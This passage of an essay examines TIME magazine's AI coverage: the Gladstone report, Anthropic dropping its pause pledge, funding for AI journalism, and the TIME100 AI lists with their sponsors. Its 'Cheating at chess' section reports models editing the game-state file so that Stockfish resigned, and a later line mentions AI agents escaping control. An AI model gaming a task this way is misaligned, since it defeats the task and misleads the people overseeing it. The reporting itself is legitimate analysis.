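Epoch also predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, thought there was plenty left, and Amodei put the chance that a data shortage would interrupt progress at about 10%. Both had an interest in sounding confident, but they were right. Progress has not slowed as of the end of 2026, partly because developers found ways to train models by trial and error instead of on ever more text.

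Henshall ended with Amodei's warning to the Senate that within two or three years AI might give many people scientific knowledge that even experts lacked, including knowledge useful for biological weapons. In May 2025, within that period, TIME reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was the company's first model to need stricter safeguards. Evaluators had found that it might help novices build such weapons.

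Deciding when a model has become that dangerous depends on testing. In March 2024, Henshall reported on METR, a Berkeley group that tests how well models can act on their own, and found that the testers were still working out how to run such tests.

### A report for the State Department

On March 11, 2024, Billy Perrigo published an exclusive about a report that the U.S. State Department had commissioned. The report warned that AI could, in the worst case, become an "extinction-level threat to the human species". That warning was familiar by then, and the report was news mainly because of who had paid for it and its recommendations.

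The department had given a $250,000 contract to Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI. Gladstone interviewed more than 200 people, including government employees and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and wrote a 247-page report. It worried that people could use AI as a weapon and that developers could lose control of it, and it thought competition made both more likely.

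According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, Gladstone wanted Congress to make it a crime to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. A new federal agency would set the limit, perhaps just above what GPT-4 had needed. Companies would also need permission to train or release models above a second, lower limit. Gladstone suggested the government consider banning companies and others from publishing powerful models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, possibly with jail terms for offenders. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote Gladstone's report, called this an "extremely challenging recommendation", but said that nobody can take weights back once they are public.

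A year after Yudkowsky's essay, a government contractor, Gladstone, was recommending a legal ceiling on training runs. Its proposal was much milder than his. It called for a national law with no threat of airstrikes, and the agency could raise the ceiling as evidence of safety accumulated, whereas Yudkowsky's ceiling would only come down. Gladstone recognized the problem in Henshall's chart, that controlling computing power may eventually stop working if algorithms keep improving. It raised the possibility of blocking the publication of more efficient methods but conceded that this might be unfeasible.

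Calling the report "government-commissioned" made it sound more official than it was. Perrigo noted that its first page said the recommendations did not reflect the government's views, and the State Department did not answer his questions. The interviews are good evidence of what people inside the companies feared, but they cannot establish how likely those fears are to come true. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) that there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats".

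Greg Allen, a policy expert in Washington, told Perrigo that the government was extremely unlikely to outlaw training runs unless something shocking happened. So far, the government has not outlawed them. Gladstone's third author, Mark Beall, had left to start a political fundraising group that aimed to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024, but Congress did not pass any.

TIME also kept publishing opinion pieces about regulation. In one from August 2024, Hendrycks argued for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed.

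### Cheating at chess

In February 2025 Harry Booth reported on an experiment that gave concrete support to the worry about control. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, told seven models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any of them or any human. Each model had a scratchpad for its reasoning, which the researchers could read.

When OpenAI's o1-preview was losing one chess game to Stockfish, it wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". It then edited the file that recorded the pieces' positions, which made Stockfish resign. Over hundreds of trials, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% and succeeded in 6%. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after hints from the researchers.

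Palisade's researchers suspected that the cause was large-scale reinforcement learning, a newer training method that rewards a model for solving problems by trial and error. It had brought rapid gains in mathematics and programming, but it can also reward shortcuts that nobody intended. "You train them to be relentless," Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME.

Booth explained why the percentages are less reliable than they look. OpenAI can change a model without telling anyone, and o1-preview had cheated more in early tests than it did later. OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini did not cheat at all, perhaps because the company had made its models more honest, or perhaps because it had only blocked this kind of cheating. The setup also matters, because the researchers gave the models an almost impossible task and access to the game's files. A model that edits the file may have misunderstood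 what the researchers wanted rather than decided to defy them, which is less sinister but still a problem for anyone who uses such a model for a real task.

Alfaro, in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, objected that TIME's account implied that the models had a basic form of consciousness. TIME's account doesn't imply this, because a program can find and use a loophole without being aware of anything. But the headline did invite the misunderstanding by describing AI as cheating when it "thinks it will lose".

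### Person of the Year

On December 11, 2025, TIME named "The Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. One of the covers reworked the 1932 photograph of ironworkers eating lunch on a girder above New York, replacing the workers with Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the chip company heads Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li. Sam Jacobs, the editor in chief, argued that nobody had affected the year more than the people who designed and built AI.

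That is hard to dispute as a judgment about influence, and the title has never implied good character. The picture was a stranger choice. Many people online disliked seeing executives, several of them billionaires, in the seats of laborers. TIME's own reporting gives that complaint some support. Perrigo had shown how much of ChatGPT's safety depended on Kenyans earning less than $2 an hour, and Andrew R. Chow had spent part of 2025 reporting on Memphis residents who were fighting the pollution from Musk's data center. Three of the people on the girder had also signed the 2023 statement that their technology might cause human extinction.

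### Anthropic's pledge

Amodei's company, Anthropic, was soon back in the magazine. Since September 2023 it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level and the safeguards were not ready. The stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 came from this policy. Of all the promises by leading companies, the promise to pause came closest to what the pause letter had asked for.

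On February 24, 2026, Perrigo reported in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that Anthropic was giving up the promise. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The evidence is very strong, because the company confirmed the change on the record and its new policy took effect the same day. Anthropic clearly cooperated with Perrigo, but the headline was unflattering to the company.

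Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the promise with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and published risk reports, with provisions for outside review. Semafor quoted a board member who preferred flexible responses to binding commitments. Flexibility is useful, but a binding commitment is meant to hold when a company is later tempted to break it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* noted that such policies had served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, so the change matters beyond Anthropic.

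Kaplan reasons much like the sprinter in Grace's essay: if others are going to run across the ice anyway, one careful walker does not keep it from breaking. Grace answered that the crowd should agree to walk, and Kaplan's argument applies only to a company acting alone. Still, nearly three years after the "End of Humanity" issue, the company best known for caution had behaved much as Hendrycks predicted.

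### Who pays for the reporters

TIME has continued to expand its AI coverage. It started an AI newsletter, In the Loop, in 2025, published a feature on OpenAI by Alex Heath in August 2026, and has announced AI reporting posts in London, Washington and San Francisco. Outside funders have paid for some of its reporters.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains journalists and places them in newsrooms for nine months. In 2024 it paid stipends of up to $50,000. It chose five full-time fellows from more than 950 applicants for its first class in 2023, and placed three of them at TIME. The magazine later hired one, who expected to cover global development rather than AI. TIME took fellows again from the 2024 class and was among the host newsrooms in 2025.

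Much of Tarbell's money comes from people who worry about advanced AI. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Tarbell's funders, who include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes the institute's $150,000 grant, which was for a separate program that pays established journalists to report on present and future harms from AI.

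The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* accused these donors of paying to "insert reporters in major newsrooms", including TIME's, and said those reporters then amplify the donors' concerns. OpenAI complained to NBC News about an article involving a reporter on the fellowship. In Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tarbell said it keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write.

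A firewall can stop a donor from ordering or killing a story, but it doesn't affect who gets hired. Tarbell posted its call for 2026 applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people concerned about AI risk. It said it wanted people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence" and that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". A donor who wants more coverage of AI risk can get it without contacting an editor, by paying for reporters who already find the subject important.

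That influences which subjects get covered, but it does not make the resulting stories wrong. Readers can judge a story by its evidence, and the best of TIME's AI reporting relies on documents, payslips and on-the-record statements from executives. The fellowship also did not create the magazine's interest in the subject. Perrigo was investigating Facebook's moderators for TIME in February 2022, before Tarbell had chosen its first class. TIME also takes money from AI companies, which have opposing interests.

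## The TIME100 AI lists and the business around them

TIME published its first TIME100 AI list on September 7, 2023, about five months after Yudkowsky's essay. It has named 100 people every year since, and it sells sponsorships for dinners and talks where many of them meet. Some of its sponsors and business partners have executives on the list, so how TIME chooses people matters.

### How TIME makes a list

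For the first edition, in 2023, editors and reporters spent months collecting recommendations from dozens of sources, including industry leaders. Jacobs (2023) wrote in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* that they cut hundreds of nominations to 100 and interviewed nearly everyone on the final list. Executive editor Naina Bajekal led the project that year, followed by Emma Barker and Ayesha Javed in 2024 and Javed in 2025 and 2026. The method has changed little, except that in 2024 the editors also consulted people from the 2023 list.

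TIME sorts the honorees into four categories but doesn't rank them. Most Leaders run companies. Innovators include startup founders and artists, Shapers include politicians, campaigners and investors, and most Thinkers are researchers. The boundaries are loose. TIME called Dario Amodei a Leader in 2023 and a Shaper in 2024, though he was chief executive of Anthropic both times.

A reporter writes a short profile for each entry, and some profiles contain news. The commentary site The State of AI (2026) picked out the 2026 entry on Yann LeCun, who told TIME that Mark Zuckerberg had phoned him on a Sunday to talk him out of leaving Meta. Zuckerberg sarcastically wished him luck raising money for a new company. By March LeCun had raised $1.03 billion to pursue his view that bigger language models will never reach human-level intelligence.

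### The four editions

The first list included 43 chief executives, founders and co-founders, and 41 women and nonbinary people, according to TIME's press release (2023). The youngest honoree was Sneha Revanur, the 18-year-old leader of the youth group Encode Justice, and the oldest was Geoffrey Hinton, at 76. The Shapers included Yudkowsky and Richard Mathenge, an organizer of the content moderators' union whose founding in Nairobi TIME had covered that spring. The Thinkers included two skeptics of AI extinction risk, LeCun and Emily Bender, so the list represented the debate better than the "End of Humanity" issue had.

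The second list came out in September 2024. According to TIME's editor's letter (2024), 91 of the 100 names were new. The honorees ranged from 15-year-old Francesca Mani, who campaigns for victims of deepfakes, to 77-year-old Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist. The nine people on both lists were Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, Eric Schmidt, Ilya Sutskever, and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Jan Leike.

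Elon Musk was not among them, although his company xAI was building an enormous GPU cluster in Memphis at the time. TIME did include Scarlett Johansson. OpenAI had withdrawn one of ChatGPT's voices after she complained that it sounded like hers. She had influenced an AI company, but her influence was much narrower than Musk's.

Musk returned to the list in 2025. According to TIME's print issue of September 8 (2025), only 16 people on the third list had appeared before. Ten of them are in the Leaders category of TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025), so turnover was much lower among the people who run the biggest companies. The newcomers included Pope Leo XIV, whom the editor's letter counted among those warning about AI.

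TIME published the fourth list on August 27, 2026. Jacobs called the field "explosive and divisive," according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026). His examples included Amodei's fight with the Pentagon and Larry Ellison's race to build data centers for Oracle. Altman and Amodei have been on all four lists.

The biggest change since 2023 is the larger share of Leaders chosen for hardware. Seven of the 26 Leaders in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) are there for chips or data centers, including Ellison, Hock Tan of Broadcom and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) has two such Leaders out of 25, Huang and an Intel executive. The State of AI reported the same shift but slightly overstated it. It put the heads of Micron and Cerebras among the 2026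 Leaders, while TIME lists both as Innovators. It also described the 2023 Leaders as mostly laboratory founders and academics, but they were company executives, founders and investors, and TIME gave none of them an academic title.

Reuters also noted the Chinese presence on the 2026 list. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面，华为何庭波共11位华人上榜* (2026), counted 11 honorees of Chinese descent, down from 13 the year before. These counts include people outside mainland China, such as Fei-Fei Li, who works in California, and, in 2025, Huang and the head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The number from mainland Chinese companies and institutions grew from three in 2023 to five in 2024 and ten in 2026. The ten include the founder of Manus, a startup that Meta bought in late 2025.

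TIME also named several critics of the industry in 2026, among them Senator Bernie Sanders and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. It listed A.G. Sulzberger, whose New York Times is suing OpenAI, as a Leader. Earlier lists also had some critics with institutions behind them, although The State of AI thought this was new. The 2023 list had two members of Congress, and the 2024 list had the presidents of the Writers Guild of America West and the country's largest teachers' union, as well as Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission. But Shuler speaks for far more workers than the earlier union leaders did, and Sanders has gone further than most politicians, telling TIME, "I think we have to stop the development of superintelligence."

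### People working on catastrophic risk

Yudkowsky had demanded much the same thing in TIME three years earlier. One can measure how much of the lists went to people with his concerns by counting the honorees whose main public work was preventing large-scale harm from advanced AI, such as mass deaths or a loss of human control. This count excludes people who mainly ran companies that build AI, even if they often talked about the danger, and people who mainly worked on other problems, such as bias.

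Ten people on the 2023 list, which the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune printed almost in full, meet that test. They are Yudkowsky, Hinton, Bengio, Leike, Dan Hendrycks, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's task force on advanced AI.

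Nine people on the 2024 list meet this test. Bengio and Leike were returning from 2023. The others were Helen Toner, who had been on the OpenAI board that fired Altman; Katja Grace, who wrote TIME's thin-ice essay; Beth Barnes, who founded the testing group METR; Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety concerns; Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung of Britain's AI Safety Institute; and Elizabeth Kelly, who directed its American counterpart. A looser test would add Sutskever in both years, and Chris Olah and Amanda Askell of Anthropic in 2024.

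The 2024 list included nine people who worked on AI safety, about as many as in 2023, but their roles were different. Most of the best-known safety figures on the 2023 list had warned the public about AI, including Yudkowsky, Hinton, Hendrycks, Tegmark and Russell. None of those five was on the 2024 list, and four of that year's nine worked at organizations that test AI models, three of them for governments. Britain and the United States had both set up AI safety institutes between the two lists, which fits this change. Yudkowsky's absence doesn't show that TIME had lost interest in him, because nearly everybody on the first list was missing from the second. Nine people appeared on both lists, two of them safety researchers.

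Two years are also too few to establish a trend. TIME honored both Russell and Bengio in 2025. In 2026 it chose Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who thinks AI's safety should advance together with its abilities. According to 凤凰网, Zhou set up a team that March to assess models from around the world and develop a way to manage their most serious risks.

### Power, fame and missing names

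A common complaint about the lists is that "influential" can mean almost anything. The State of AI compared Liang Mong Song, who helps run the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, with Paris Hilton. Liang's decisions limit what chips China can make, while Hilton is listed because she has a large audience. TIME does put them in different categories. Вильтовский (2026), in *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ*, lists Hilton as a Shaper, along with Sanders and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Fame can also matter, because politicians respond to public opinion. Still, most people will see only the headline, which calls both Liang and Hilton influential.

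The method also has a weakness, which is that prominent people in AI will tend to suggest people they already know and admire. Consulting former honorees makes this worse. TIME's editors clearly look elsewhere as well, since they have chosen African content moderators, a teenage campaigner and a woman who studies dolphins. But the bias mainly affects who is left out. A list based on reputation will usually be late to include people like Liang Wenfeng, who was not on the 2024 list. TIME added him in 2025, after his company DeepSeek had startled American investors with a cheap and powerful model.

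The strangest omission was Jensen Huang's in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (2026) pointed out that Huang had been on every earlier list and was one of the "Architects of AI" TIME had made its Person of the Year eight months before. Nvidia's only honoree in 2026 was Josh Parker, its head of sustainability, though TIME included people from Nvidia's rivals, one of its memory suppliers and two of its biggest customers. The omission of Su, who runs AMD, the second-largest maker of AI graphics chips, is less strange because she was not on the 2023 or 2024 lists either.

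According to TIME, as reported by 凤凰网, the editors choose the 100 people who best represent the year's important trends. With that aim, they might reasonably drop Huang after three years to make room for somebody with a newer story. Вильтовский instead took the absence of Huang and others as a sign that TIME's attention had moved from suppliers of computing power to developers of applications, which is unlikely because the list includes seven chip and data center Leaders. But if the editors are choosing people to represent trends, the list's title is wrong. Huang did not become less influential in 2026, and anyone who uses the list to judge who has power over AI will be misled about the industry's most important supplier.

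### Sponsors and dinners

TIME has built events around the list from the start. In 2023 Meta was the presenting partner of a dinner for women in AI, and Intel presented a series of talks. TIME held other talks at Dreamforce, the annual conference of Salesforce, Marc Benioff's company. By the second list, TIME had gathered honorees in San Francisco and Dubai and was planning another event in San Francisco and one in London.

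PepsiCo was the main sponsor of the San Francisco dinner in 2025. TIME's press release (2025) also named the consulting firm Cognizant, the investment firm General Catalyst and the chipmaker Qualcomm as partners. The chief executives of Cognizant and Qualcomm were both Leaders on that year's list.

The State of AI reported that Deloitte was the main sponsor in 2026, with Booking.com and Cognizant below it. Executives from all three were due to speak at a dinner on September 14, alongside honorees such as the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. TIME had already held AI events that year in Davos, Cannes, New York and San Francisco, and planned a leadership forum in Washington for 2027.

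The State of AI argued that the list therefore also serves to fill these rooms with people sponsors want to meet. That seems right. In his 2024 letter, Jacobs called the honorees a community and said that the editors had looked for "the best new additions" to it. High turnover also suits this business, because each edition brings dozens of new guests and new companies eager to announce the honor. The robot maker AgiBot and the image library Shutterstock issued press releases on the day the 2026 list came out.

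### Owners and AI partners

Jacobs disclosed in 2023 that the Benioffs, who own TIME, had also invested in AI companies, as had Salesforce. He said TIME had noted these investments "where relevant." Salesforce's investment arm had by then backed Anthropic, Cohere and Hugging Face, and the chief executives of all three were on the list. In his letter for the 2025 print issue, Jacobs mentioned TIME's AI partners but not the owners' investments.

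In June 2024 TIME made a licensing deal with OpenAI that lets ChatGPT use TIME's current articles and archive to answer questions. ChatGPT has to credit TIME and link to the original, and TIME can use OpenAI's technology to build products. A month later TIME joined a program in which Perplexity, an AI search company, shares advertising revenue with publishers. The heads of OpenAI and Perplexity were both on the TIME100 AI list that September. In 2025 Jacobs wrote that such partnerships had helped make TIME one of the sources ChatGPT cites most.

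Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models, has helped TIME build products. The two companies started with audio briefings in the summer of 2025 and in November launched the TIME AI Agent, which lets readers ask questions about the magazine's journalism. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, was on the TIME100 AI list in 2023, before the partnership, and again in 2025, when he was working for Meta.

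TIME has also started selling advertisements meant to be read by AI systems. In the summer of 2026, the version of the list pages that it prepares for AI agents included a long sponsored section about Ally, an online bank. The section contains facts, questions and answers that a chatbot could easily repeat. One of the questions is "What bank is best for everyday spending and saving?" TIME labels the section as sponsored content, but a person who gets the answer from a chatbot might never see the label.

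Another possible conflict comes from the opposite side of the AI debate. In 2024 TIME listed Cari Tuna, president of Open Philanthropy, as a Leader. Open Philanthropy was the main funder of the Tarbell fellowship, through which two of the list's reporters, Harry Booth and Tharin Pillay, had come to the magazine. TIME disclosed this at the bottom of the list and said it was editorially independent of both organizations.

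### Evidence of influence

All of these are conflicts of interest, because TIME has a financial reason to please people it is supposed to judge. But there is no public evidence that money has changed the list. The State of AI, which is critical of the business, found no sign that sponsors affect who gets named.

The most awkward pattern involves Salesforce, the company of TIME's owners, which had an executive on each of the first three lists. So did OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, but they matter much more to AI. Salesforce sells AI to many businesses, so each choice is defensible on its own, but TIME could more easily have defended leaving its executives out. Cognizant's place among the 2025 Leaders raises a similar question.

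Other cases suggest that business ties did not secure favorable treatment. Meta paid for the 2023 dinner, but Zuckerberg was not on that year's list, and LeCun, Meta's one honoree, was an obvious choice. Cognizant sponsored the events again in 2026, but its chief executive was no longer a Leader. OpenAI received unflattering coverage despite its deal with TIME. The feature TIME ran beside the 2026 list described a year of departing executives, public backlash and AI agents that escaped the company's control. TIME also honored Sulzberger while his newspaper was suing OpenAI.

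These examples make it unlikely that TIME simply sold places on its lists. They can't rule out subtler influence, such as an editor choosing a partner's executive over an equally good candidate. To check for that, an outsider would need the names of the hundreds of people TIME considered and rejected.
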